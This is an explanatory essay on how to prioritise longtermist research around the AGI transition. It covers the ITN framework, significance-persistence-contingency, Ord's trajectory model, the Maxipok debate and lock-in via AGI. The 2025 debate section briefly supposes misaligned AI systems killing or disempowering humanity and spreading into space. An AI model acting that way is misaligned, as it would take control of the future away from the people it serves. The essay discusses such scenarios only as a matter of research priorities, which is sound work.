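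This exception matters a lot here because research on the post-AGI transition is a very young field. With square-root returns, raising *W* from 10 to 1,000 cuts the value of the next unit of work by a factor of 10. With logarithmic returns, the same increase cuts it by a factor of 100, so someone who wrongly assumed them would penalise the busier problem ten times too heavily.

Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) starts with a problem where doubling the resources solves 10% of it. If another problem is ten times less tractable, solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and few solvable problems need that much. If it is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves it completely. Someone who accepts that one problem is 300 times bigger than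 another therefore can't easily dismiss the bigger one as intractable.

The exceptions are problems that nobody knows how to attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that this was why Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Finding out whether an AI system has experiences may turn out to be a similar problem. A commenter on the same post called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", an assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody needed that assumption, because people knew enough to see that raising spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have solved the problem, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

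### Significance, persistence and contingency

A second framework starts from an event, such as the passing of a law, instead of a problem. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider some feature of the world that the event brings about or prolongs. Let *V* be the total value the feature contributes and *T* the time it lasts, given that the event happens. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences the event makes to them, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

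- significance = Δ*V*/Δ*T*, the average value per year during the extra time;
- persistence = *T*;
- contingency = Δ*T*/*T*, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event.

The product of significance, persistence and contingency is Δ*V*, the value that the event adds. In MacAskill and colleagues' worked example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods if the event happens, but would exist only in the second and third otherwise. Its persistence is therefore 4 and its contingency is ½. The two extra periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, an average of 4.5 per period, which is the significance. The product is 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9.

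The prevalence of QWERTY keyboards, a layout that dates from the 1870s, is one historical example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the layout lasts 200 years and wastes a million hours of typing a year. If other manufacturers would have introduced it 20 years later anyway, the original choice has a contingency of 0.1 and accounts for 1 million × 200 × 0.1 = 20 million wasted hours. If nobody else would ever have chosen it, the contingency is 1 and the choice accounts for all 200 million. The keyboards are the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't show which figure is right.

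These definitions work for events that change how long something lasts, but not for a reform that makes a permanent court fairer, because Δ*T* is then zero and the definitions divide by it. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues instead define significance as *V*/*T* and contingency as Δ*V*/*V*. If the reform makes the court 5% more valuable, its contingency is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048.

Neither version includes the resources needed to bring the event about. MacAskill and colleagues intend their framework mainly for estimating importance, which people can then combine with tractability and neglectedness.

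### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of civilisation at each moment against time. This value might be happiness minus suffering, or something richer, as long as it makes sense to add it up over the years. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If the future lasts τ years and the average height of the curve is *v̄*, the total is *v̄* × τ. The height is *v*₀ today and *v*τ at the end.

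Ord then considers four small, permanent changes to this curve. An advancement shifts it to the left, so that civilisation reaches every later stage δ*t* years sooner. A speed-up compresses it horizontally by a factor γ, so that if γ is 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by a constant amount δ*v*, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a factor *g*.

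| Change | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if progress brings the end forward | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | (*v*τ − *v*₀)δ*t* | −*v*₀δ*t* | A higher final level |
| Speed-up | (*v*τ − *v̄*)(1 − 1/γ)τ | −*v̄*(1 − 1/γ)τ | Height and length |
| Gain | δ*v* × τ | The same | Length |
| Enhancement | (*g* − 1)*v̄*τ | The same | Height and length |

(The last column assumes a fixed end date. A speed-up also needs the final level to be above the average.)

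If something like the death of the Sun fixes the end date, advancing everything by a year means civilisation skips one year at today's level and gains one more at the final level. It still passes through all the same stages in between, so the gain in the first row doesn't grow with the number of years that follow. Suppose today's level is 1 and civilisation spends a million years at 1,000. If it then declines to 1 before the end, the advancement is worth nothing. If it instead stays at 1,000 until the end, the advancement is worth 999, whether the plateau lasts a million years or a billion.

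If progress also brings the end forward, perhaps by leading to a technology that kills everyone, civilisation loses one year at today's level and gains nothing in return. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that the case for faster progress in general is weak until people know more about how progress affects extinction. He suggests studying that connection, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

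Permanent changes are also hard to find. A chemist whose discovery a rival would have made ten years later has improved only those ten years. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks its first inventors probably brought a speed-up forward rather than causing it. He considers improvements to humanity's values shortly before a lock-in among the most likely true enhancements. Lowering near-term existential risk works like an enhancement of the expected future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the future's expected value by 1.0125. (Whether survival should therefore come before quality is a separate dispute.) If the future is a high plateau lasting a million years, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival looks much more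 achievable, since a one-year advancement might take a year's effort from everyone alive.

### Two proposals and three rankings

Two invented proposals show how the frameworks can give different results. The first is an income guarantee that would give everyone on Earth a share of what AI systems produce. The second is a law that would forbid the mistreatment of digital minds. Suppose civilisation is worth 1,000 units a year today and will last another 1,000 years.

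| | Income guarantee | Minds law |
|---|---|---|
| Value per year at today's scale | 20 units | 10 units (1% of civilisation's value) |
| People working on it | 200 | 10 |
| Share solved by doubling that number | 10% | 10% |
| If nobody secures it now | It never happens | It happens 50 years later |

Someone using ITN would probably define the scale of each problem as the value of having the measure in place for 1,000 years, which is 20,000 units for the guarantee and 10,000 for the law. One more person adds 0.5% to the work on the guarantee and solves 0.05% of the problem, which is worth 10 units. One more person adds 10% to the work on the law and solves 1% of the problem, which is worth 100 units, or ten times as much.

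Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency reverses the order and puts the guarantee ahead by a factor of 40. Securing the guarantee now is worth 20 × 1,000 × 1 = 20,000 units. The law was coming anyway, so its contingency is 50/1,000 = 0.05, and securing it now is worth 10 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 500 units.

In Ord's terms, the guarantee is a gain, assuming that the number of people on Earth stays about the same however many minds come to exist elsewhere. The law is a 1% enhancement that lasts only 50 years, until the later law would have arrived. If civilisation never grows, the guarantee is again worth 20,000 units and the law 500. If AI instead makes civilisation 100 times as valuable almost immediately, mainly by adding digital minds, the guarantee is still worth 20,000, but the law is worth more, at 1% × 100,000 × 50 = 50,000. If the future also lasts 10,000 years instead of 1,000,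 the guarantee is worth 200,000, which is again more than the law.

The arithmetic in these calculations is correct, but each leaves something out. The ITN estimate left out the fact that the law was coming anyway. The second calculation left out cost, and it also left out growth because it took significance at today's scale. Ord's formulas include growth but not cost. With all of these included in one calculation, an extra person's year is worth 10 units on the guarantee and 5*h* units on the law, where *h* is the average value of civilisation over the next 50 years as a multiple of today's. The law is the better choice if *h* is more than 2. The choice therefore depends on a forecast for the next 50 years, and the length of the future matters only because it sets the value of the guarantee.

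### Where the estimates go wrong

Loose use of ITN leads to double counting. People mark asteroid defence down as intractable because others have already done the easy work, and then mark it down again as crowded. Keeping to the definitions of the three ratios prevents this, but the ratios must also all describe the same problem. Someone who combines the importance of "a good future with AI" with the neglectedness of "legal standing for digital minds" will get a high score that describes neither problem. Scores can mislead even when the boundaries of a problem are consistent. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is a particularly promising part of it, so a motivated person can improve a problem's score by redrawing its boundaries.

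*Against neglectedness* points out that an untouched problem has no ITN score, because any work on it is an infinite percentage increase. This makes ITN hard to use in a field where many questions have no one working on them. 80,000 Hours usually assumes that every problem already gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. At Forethought's costs, that would mean treating an untouched question as if it already had about three full-time researchers, and the score would mostly reflect that assumption.

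The essay also objects that some work yields almost nothing until somebody finishes it. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so the last step of the work isn't worth less than the first. Expected returns can still be logarithmic if nobody knows whether a problem needs one year of work or a thousand, and every order of magnitude is about equally likely, because each doubling of effort then has about the same chance of finishing it. This argument doesn't apply when people know roughly how much work remains.

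Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If each of the three ITN estimates is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the comparison between two problems is typically wrong by a factor of nearly 300. That is larger than the hundredfold difference that gives 80,000 Hours reasonable confidence. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three instead, the comparison is typically wrong by a factor of about 15, so a hundredfold difference is informative.

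The assumption that significance and persistence are independent is doubtful, and if they are related, multiplying their averages can give the wrong expected value even when each average is right. Suppose a new institution will either do 1 unit of good a year for 10 years or 100 units a year for 1,000 years, with equal probability. Its expected value is about 50,000 units. Now suppose instead that the version doing 100 units a year is stricter and is quickly repealed, so the equally likely outcomes are 100 units a year for 10 years and 1 unit a year for 1,000 years. The expected value is then only 1,000 units. Average significance is 50.5 and average persistence is 505 in both cases, so multiplying the averages gives about 25,500 both times.

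MacAskill and colleagues warn about this, and define the factors under uncertainty so that their product is correct. They define significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration. But to calculate significance directly, people must already know the change in expected value, which is what they wanted to find out. *Responding to Various criticisms of the ITN Framework* (2025) discusses correction terms for correlated factors in ITN, but says they are probably too unwieldy to use.

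All three frameworks also favour questions that are easy to formalise. To estimate that doubling the effort on a problem would solve 10% of it, someone must first define a solution. That is fairly easy for a technical check on AI-assisted coups and very hard for the question of what people owe to digital minds. Ord's model covers only value that people can add up over time, and he notes that it leaves out personal freedoms and rules that nobody may break. Someone who thinks that owning a digital mind is wrong whatever the consequences can't express that objection as a height on the curve. Bostrom's early requirement that research questions at FHI be open to analysis was sensible for a small institute, but it also favours questions that are easy to formalise. A low score for a question that is hard to formalise may only mean that nobody has found a good way to measure progress on it.

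No factor accounts for when people do the work, which is the most serious omission for anyone planning research. Two questions can have identical ITN scores even though governments will settle one in 2028 and the other in 2060. Cotton-Barratt argued in his 2016 talk that if a challenge arrives next year, people five years from now can't work on it, so people today should take the early challenges first. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to allow for future effort on a problem. Contingency captures part of this, since it covers whether something would happen anyway, but it compares acting with not acting rather than acting now with acting in ten years. Ord's δ*t* is how much sooner results arrive, and it doesn't identify the best date to start.

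Logarithmic returns at least show how the benefit of early work fades as others join the field, since a given piece of extra work adds progress in proportion to 1/*W*. Suppose a researcher adds 10% to all the work done so far on a question, and the total then doubles every year. Her contribution is 5% of the total that others have done after one year, a little over 1% after three, and less than 0.1% after seven (sooner still if AI systems take up the question). Her work is then worth doing mainly for decisions that people will make in the first few years, or for how it changes what later researchers do.

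## Should preventing existential catastrophe come before everything else?

Many longtermists think that preventing existential catastrophe should come before all other work. The best-known form of this view is Nick Bostrom's Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A researcher who followed it strictly would work on preventing engineered plagues or AI misalignment, and would study the legal standing of digital minds or the division of space only where a mistake might cause an existential catastrophe.

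Bostrom's first reason is scale: in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that when the future is very long, a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth far more than faster progress. Ord later made a similar argument with his curve. Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians who are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

This argument puts survival ahead of speed. To put it ahead of improving the quality of the future too, Bostrom relies on a claim about how good the possible futures are. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many equally plausible scenarios vary by degrees. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, in which case securing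 an OK outcome would secure nearly all the achievable value.

### Two ways to improve the future

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject Maxipok even for people who accept strong longtermism. They compare each action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Counting the future after a catastrophe as worth nothing, the action's impact is

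*P*x*K*x − *P*b*K*b = (*P*x − *P*b)*K*b + *P*x(*K*x − *K*b).

The term (*P*x − *P*b)*K*b is the existential impact, the value gained by making catastrophe less likely. The term *P*x(*K*x − *K*b) is the trajectory impact, the value gained by making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

The two can point in opposite directions. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If survival without the world government is worth 1, then forming it has:

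- an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01;
- a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05;
- a total impact of −0.04.

Someone following Maxipok would support the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. With the same 5% loss, the world government would be better only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

The example depends on the 5% loss being certain. If the world government instead had a 95% chance of doing no harm and a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that made the future worthless, the expected value would still be 0.95. But the whole loss of 0.04 would now be existential impact, because the probability of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. Maxipok would then correctly reject the world government. So the dispute is largely about whether the ways of damaging the future mostly reduce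 its value slightly or mostly increase the chance of losing nearly all of it.

### Dichotomy and its three defences

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that would make Maxipok safe to follow. It holds that possible futures cluster at two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and that nothing people do can move the future outside the two clusters. Maxipok then follows if people can shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them. Any action that is near-best overall must then be close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. (For instance, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.)

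Dichotomy looks false at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. But there are three serious arguments for Dichotomy.

Perhaps societies converge, so that any decent civilisation eventually becomes a near-best one. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they could never change his mind. Cultural evolution might push societies towards a single form, but people who understood that pressure could coordinate to resist it.

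A better argument for convergence is that a rich enough future might devote nearly all its resources to moral ends. People's selfish wants are satisfied fairly quickly, whereas someone who wants to do good can always do more of it. Suppose a person gets ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* on herself and 0.000001*y* from spending *y* on doing good. She spends her first million on herself, because until then another unit of selfish spending satisfies her more, and she spends the rest on doing good. If she has a billion, she spends 99.9% of it on doing good, even though she cares very little about morality.

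The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that these are the right ends. A believer might spend the fortune on endless temples. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. And if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy all of them.

A commenter on the version that MacAskill and Assadi posted to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, tried to defend convergence. The commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than something particular such as improving chickens' lives, might pool their evidence and come to share the same moral beliefs. Their societies would then resemble one another, whether or not the beliefs were true. That could produce a cluster, but only if most people with power want to do whatever is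 right, and the dictator who refuses to listen does not.

Perhaps there is a limit to how good the world can be, and most futures in which people survive come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and very little suffering, on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. Most people would feel that this future has at least a large share of the value of the best possible one. They wouldn't give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

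To see the effect of the limit, suppose value is 1 − e^(−*W*/10), where *W* is total welfare and today's level is 1. Today's world then has about 10% of the greatest possible value, a future with 30 times today's welfare has 95%, and one with 1,000 times has practically all of it. These results depend on where the limit is. If the 10 in the formula were 0.1, the world would already be practically at the limit, and longtermists would have no great future to protect. If it were a billion, a future with 1,000 times today's welfare would have only a millionth of the possible value, and the quality of the future would again matter enormously.

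A limit on value also makes the value of present actions depend on distant facts. If the limit applies to the welfare of the whole universe, people would need to know about ancient societies and alien civilisations before deciding what to do today. And if the universe already contains a great many other beings, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve relating value to welfare is almost straight, so someone who believes in the limit should act much as if there were none.

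The most damaging problem concerns bad futures. Ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, even if ten times as many people in paradise may not seem ten times as good. If badness has no limit, the worst futures can't all have values close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi argue that if a pleasant Solar System is already close to the upper limit of goodness, filling all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave that outcome a probability above 1 in 10²² would then have to regard human survival as bad in expectation, and so could not use this view to defend Maxipok.

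The asymmetry is a good objection to Dichotomy. The calculation with 10²² is a weaker one, since accepting it means acting on an absurdly small probability of an enormous loss, and many people accept a limit on value precisely to avoid that. The commenter who defended convergence also doubted that vast numbers of miserable lives were likely, because beings who could end their lives would do so unless somebody was tormenting them as a threat. But this argument doesn't apply to beings whose owners could stop them.

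The **extremity of the best** is the hypothesis that the most efficient use of matter and energy produces thousands of times as much value as ordinary good uses. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of that use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be whatever kind of computation yields the most pleasure per joule. If the hypothesis is true, a civilisation that made anything else would produce almost no value compared with one that made valorium. They count the hypothesis as true if ordinary uses, excluding harmful and near-best ones, have less than a thousandth of the expected efficiency of near-best uses.

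The value of the future depends on how people are likely to use resources, and some of them will be trying to do good. We therefore can't conclude that the future will probably be worthless just because almost all possible arrangements of matter are. Almost no possible arrangements of matter are working cars either, yet car factories reliably produce cars.

The evidence is mixed on whether the best human experiences are vastly better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Taken literally, if he had 40 years left and would have traded them for five hours, an hour of ecstasy was about 70,000 times as good as an average hour of the life he would have given up. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.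 On the other hand, people's perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow the same rule. Both patterns could hold at once. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if holding one baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also propose a thought experiment. Someone can have ten years as good as the best moments of her life so far, or three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of the time, so if she prefers the ten good years, she doesn't think the best possible experience is 1,200 times better than the best moments of her life. Risk aversion can't explain her answer, because neither option is a gamble. But she may be unable to imagine experiences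 that human brains can't have. Human brains didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, and a brain designed for happiness might have far better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about this defence of Dichotomy, which seems right, so Dichotomy still has an unrefuted argument in its favour.

### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and want different things. If people who produce valorium control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future has about 30% of the value it could have had. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. This is MacAskill and Assadi's best argument, because it requires no assumption about how much better valorium is. The same holds within groups, since one person may divide her wealth among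 her own pleasures, a mistaken ideology and things that are actually good.

The defender of convergence objected that dividing space among a huge number of groups might restore Dichotomy. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of producing valorium, and all groups control equal shares of resources. With four groups, the proportion of resources devoted to valorium has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the future could turn out very well or very badly. With 10,000 groups, the standard deviation is less than half a point. Nearly every future in which civilisation survives until the division would then have about 30% of the possible value, and the main task would be to survive until then.

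But if the groups all descend from one society, its laws and beliefs could raise or lower the 30% for all of them together, and averaging over 10,000 groups wouldn't remove that shared influence. The objection therefore works against efforts to change one small group among thousands, but not against efforts to change what the groups have in common before they separate.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that people should be very unsure whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who gives equal credence to a theory on which futures fall into two clusters and a theory that spreads them evenly should put plenty of probability between the clusters, so their overall distribution isn't dichotomous.

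The argument needs more care when the uncertainty is moral. If Dichotomy came with far higher stakes, it could dominate the average even for someone who thought it unlikely. Checking this requires putting the values given by different moral theories on one scale, and philosophers disagree about how to do that, or even whether it is possible. If every theory assigns the same value to the gap between the best possible outcome and nothing, the best future is no more valuable on the valorium theory than on the others. But if the scale is set so that all theories agree on the value of avoiding a stubbed toe, the best future is vastly more valuable on the valorium theory, which then dominates the average.

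MacAskill and Assadi object that the stubbed-toe scale leads to fanaticism. If someone gives 10% credence to the best uses being 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, 1% to 100,000 times and 0.1% to 10 billion times, these views add 100, 1,000 and 10 million to the average. The least likely view has the most influence, and an even more extreme one would have more. This is a good reason to distrust the scale, but the simple argument from mixing also needs some common scale when it averages over moral theories. That argument is stronger when the uncertainty is factual, such as whether societies will converge or how many groups will divide up space.

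### How much value is missing?

The quality of the future could still be a minor concern if surviving civilisations were likely to do nearly as well as possible. "The Basic Case for Better Futures" (2025), a Forethought essay on improving the futures in which civilisation survives, models the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. Survival, *S*, is the probability that civilisation survives, and flourishing, *F*, is the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best achievable.

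With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, the future is worth 0.08. Making survival certain would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future perfect would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. So the loss from poor flourishing is 36 times as large as the loss from the risk of not surviving. (The remaining 0.18 requires both improvements.)

More is lost through a lack of flourishing than through a failure to survive, but a year of work on flourishing doesn't necessarily do more good. A 1% proportional increase in either number does the same good, since raising survival from 80% to 80.8% and raising flourishing from 10% to 10.1% both add 0.0008 to their product. In the ITN framework, flourishing is the larger problem by a factor of 36, so survival is the better one to work on only if an extra year of work closes a share of its gap to 100% that is more than 36 times as large. That would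 be a big difference in tractability and neglectedness combined, but not an absurd one, because a laboratory can test whether a new air filter removes a virus, while nobody can test whether a constitution for digital minds makes the next million years better, and people don't agree on what "better" would mean.

The model also depends heavily on what the 10% stands for. It might mean that every surviving civilisation achieves about a tenth of what it could, or that survival brings a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of a nearly worthless one. In the second case Dichotomy is true, and the probability of existential catastrophe is 92%, made up of a 20% chance of not surviving and a 72% chance of surviving but having a nearly worthless future. Somebody following Maxipok would then have strong reason to work on the quality of the future. MacAskill has warned against confusing existential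 risk with the risk of not surviving, pointing out that a 20% existential risk doesn't imply an 80% chance of survival.

### Rules of thumb and weaker claims

In the most useful reply to the forum version, MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok*, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that a heuristic can't be true or false. It can only give good answers more or less often than other heuristics, and Bostrom himself offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. An example like the world government therefore shows that the rule sometimes fails, as all such rules do. In Cotton-Barratt's view, MacAskill and Assadi refute the much stronger claim that practically everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle.

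He also thinks they made their task too easy by attacking such a strong form of Dichotomy. He finds a weaker form more plausible, in which *most* of the things that could become locked in, with predictable and harmful long-term effects, would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have. These would count as existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But if such exceptions are rare, someone who follows Maxipok will seldom go wrong.

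This reply makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. On the weaker claim, someone following Maxipok can still study the treatment of digital minds or the governance of space, provided she concentrates on mistakes that would ruin nearly everything. She would look for ways to prevent the permanent enslavement of trillions of digital minds, and would spend little time on whether their wages should be 5% higher. MacAskill and Assadi would let her consider both. But Cotton-Barratt offers the 10% figure because he finds it intuitively appealing, and nobody has surveyed the possible lock-ins to see how many fall below it.

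*Beyond Existential Risk* does offer a replacement for Maxipok. Longtermists should tackle "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions include clauses that force states to renew major treaties periodically, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and spreading power among the institutions that govern AGI. Cotton-Barratt's complaint is that they never show that people who pursued this longer list would do more good than people who followed Maxipok. The complaint is fair, because the threshold identifies important subjects without showing which work on them would succeed. (A reader of the newsletter version raised the same difficulty about Maxipok itself, since people who want to reduce the risk from AI can't agree on whether to stop AI development or press on with it.)

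Another commenter thought that Maxipok's great advantage is political, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them. This is a strong objection to plans to lock in a particular vision of the good. It is a weaker objection to delay and renewal clauses, since governments with opposing values could each support these to keep their rivals from locking in their own values first. MacAskill's viatopia is likewise meant to be a state that people can aim for before they agree on the best outcome.

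### The 2025 debate

EA Forum readers debated much the same choice ten months before *Beyond Existential Risk* appeared. During the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, they voted on a scale to show how far they agreed or disagreed that, on the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive.

The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI systems killed every human and went on to build a civilisation, that wouldn't count as extinction. Most work on AI safety therefore counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. MacAskill accepts this, arguing that AI safety concerns who guides the future rather than whether there is one, since AI systems that disempowered humanity would still spread into space. One participant put the chance of extinction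 in this strict sense at much less than 1%.

In the *Discussion Thread*, one person who agreed fairly strongly with the statement said he had ignored that definition because it departed so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction. The organisers then considered counting a takeover by AI systems without consciousness or moral worth as extinction after all. Somebody objected that voters would then need to agree on what has moral worth before they could agree on what they were voting about. Two people who both thought AI takeover was the world's most urgent problem could therefore have voted at opposite ends of the scale. This makes the votes poor evidence of how the forum ranks actual projects.

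Supporters of work to prevent extinction mostly doubted that anyone knows how to improve the far future. One said he would probably be appalled now by visions of the future he would have approved of a century ago, so he would rather ensure there is a future than shape it. Opponents often doubted that the future would be good. Some cared mainly about preventing suffering and feared that digital minds would fare no better than farm animals do today. One saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist, but still prioritized the quality of their lives because so many may exist anyway.

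Participants also disagreed about which work other people would do if longtermists left it alone. In the accompanying symposium, one participant noted that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. If the danger became obvious, governments would presumably spend heavily on it, while hardly anybody would pay to make good use of distant star systems. Critics replied that officials use the $10 million figure for small trade-offs, such as whether to fund a road improvement, so it is weak evidence of what they would spend to prevent extinction. Even without that figure, it is plausible that people would spend more on preventing extinction than on improving the far future, because they have a selfish reason to want to stay alive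 and will never see the benefits of a better far future.

The symposium's hardest question was whether anything except extinction is permanent, since changes to laws or values may fade unless something locks them in. One participant thought lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, while another thought extinction was at least as likely. MacAskill and Assadi point out that doubts about the permanence of anything else wouldn't justify Maxipok, because someone with those doubts should maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives in any form. That person would have little reason to work on AI alignment, since a civilisation run by misaligned AI would still have survived.

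## Can decisions made this century last indefinitely?

Most decisions stop mattering fairly soon. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and few people could name a choice made 5,000 years ago that still makes the world predictably better or worse. Sceptics expect the effects of present choices to wash out too, because later events will override them or would have brought about the same result anyway. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel claims that nobody has good reason to think anything people can do now will noticeably improve the world more than a billion years ahead. He concludes that such remote effects should not influence decisions.

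### The rate at which effects disappear

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney quantifies this worry by assuming that each year there is the same small chance *r* that something cancels an effect. The effect then has an e^(−*rt*) chance of surviving for *t* years and lasts 1/*r* years on average. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average and has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If *r* is 1 in 1,000,000, it lasts a million years on average and has a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

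Abolishing a cruel practice stops making a difference if a later government restores the practice or would have abolished it anyway. Human extinction can also stop making a difference, if another civilisation takes humanity's place. MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that it stays empty. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as humanity should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if extinction were certain to leave this part of the universe empty.

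Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion. He deliberately keeps this figure low by assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, would raise the chance by only one percentage point. The table shows how many times more valuable the work on risk is than the health programmes.

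| Yearly chance of cancellation | Expected duration | If humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

If civilisation stays on Earth, an effect that lasts 1,000 times as long is worth 1,000 times as much. That multiple rises to over 100 billion if civilisation spreads through space at an assumed tenth of the speed of light. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so a longer-lasting effect also reaches a far larger civilisation.

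With settlement, the work on risk does better if *r* is below 0.000135, which means an expected duration of more than about 7,400 years. Without settlement, *r* must be below 0.000000012, or more than about 83 million years. This second threshold, which seems unattainable, is very sensitive to the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million cut the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System eventually produced 100 times as much value as today, a duration of about 170 years would be enough.

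Nobody knows what *r* is, and unlikely low values can account for most of an effect's expected duration. Someone who sees a 99% chance that *r* is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 1,000,000 should expect an effect to last about 11,000 years, 10,000 of which come from the 1% chance. Tarsney finds that a 1 in 1,000 chance of settlement, combined with a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* would then be as low as 1 in 1,000,000, is enough to make the work on risk 47 times as good as the health programmes. He concludes that longtermism survives the objection for people willing to maximise expected value, though its advantage may depend on probabilities so small that many people would refuse to act on them.

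He also suspects that *r* is higher for institutions and values than for extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or introduce it themselves. If he is right, work on the legal standing of digital minds looks much worse than work on preventing plagues, unless something lowers *r*.

### How AI could make a choice last

Regimes have ended because their leaders died, their successors wanted something else, their soldiers changed sides or foreigners invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to remove all these causes, for example under a world government that wants to enforce a constitution forever.

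An institution meant to last indefinitely first has to preserve what its constitution means. Written texts leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the institution's founders could rule on new ones. Whenever officials disagreed, they could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it.

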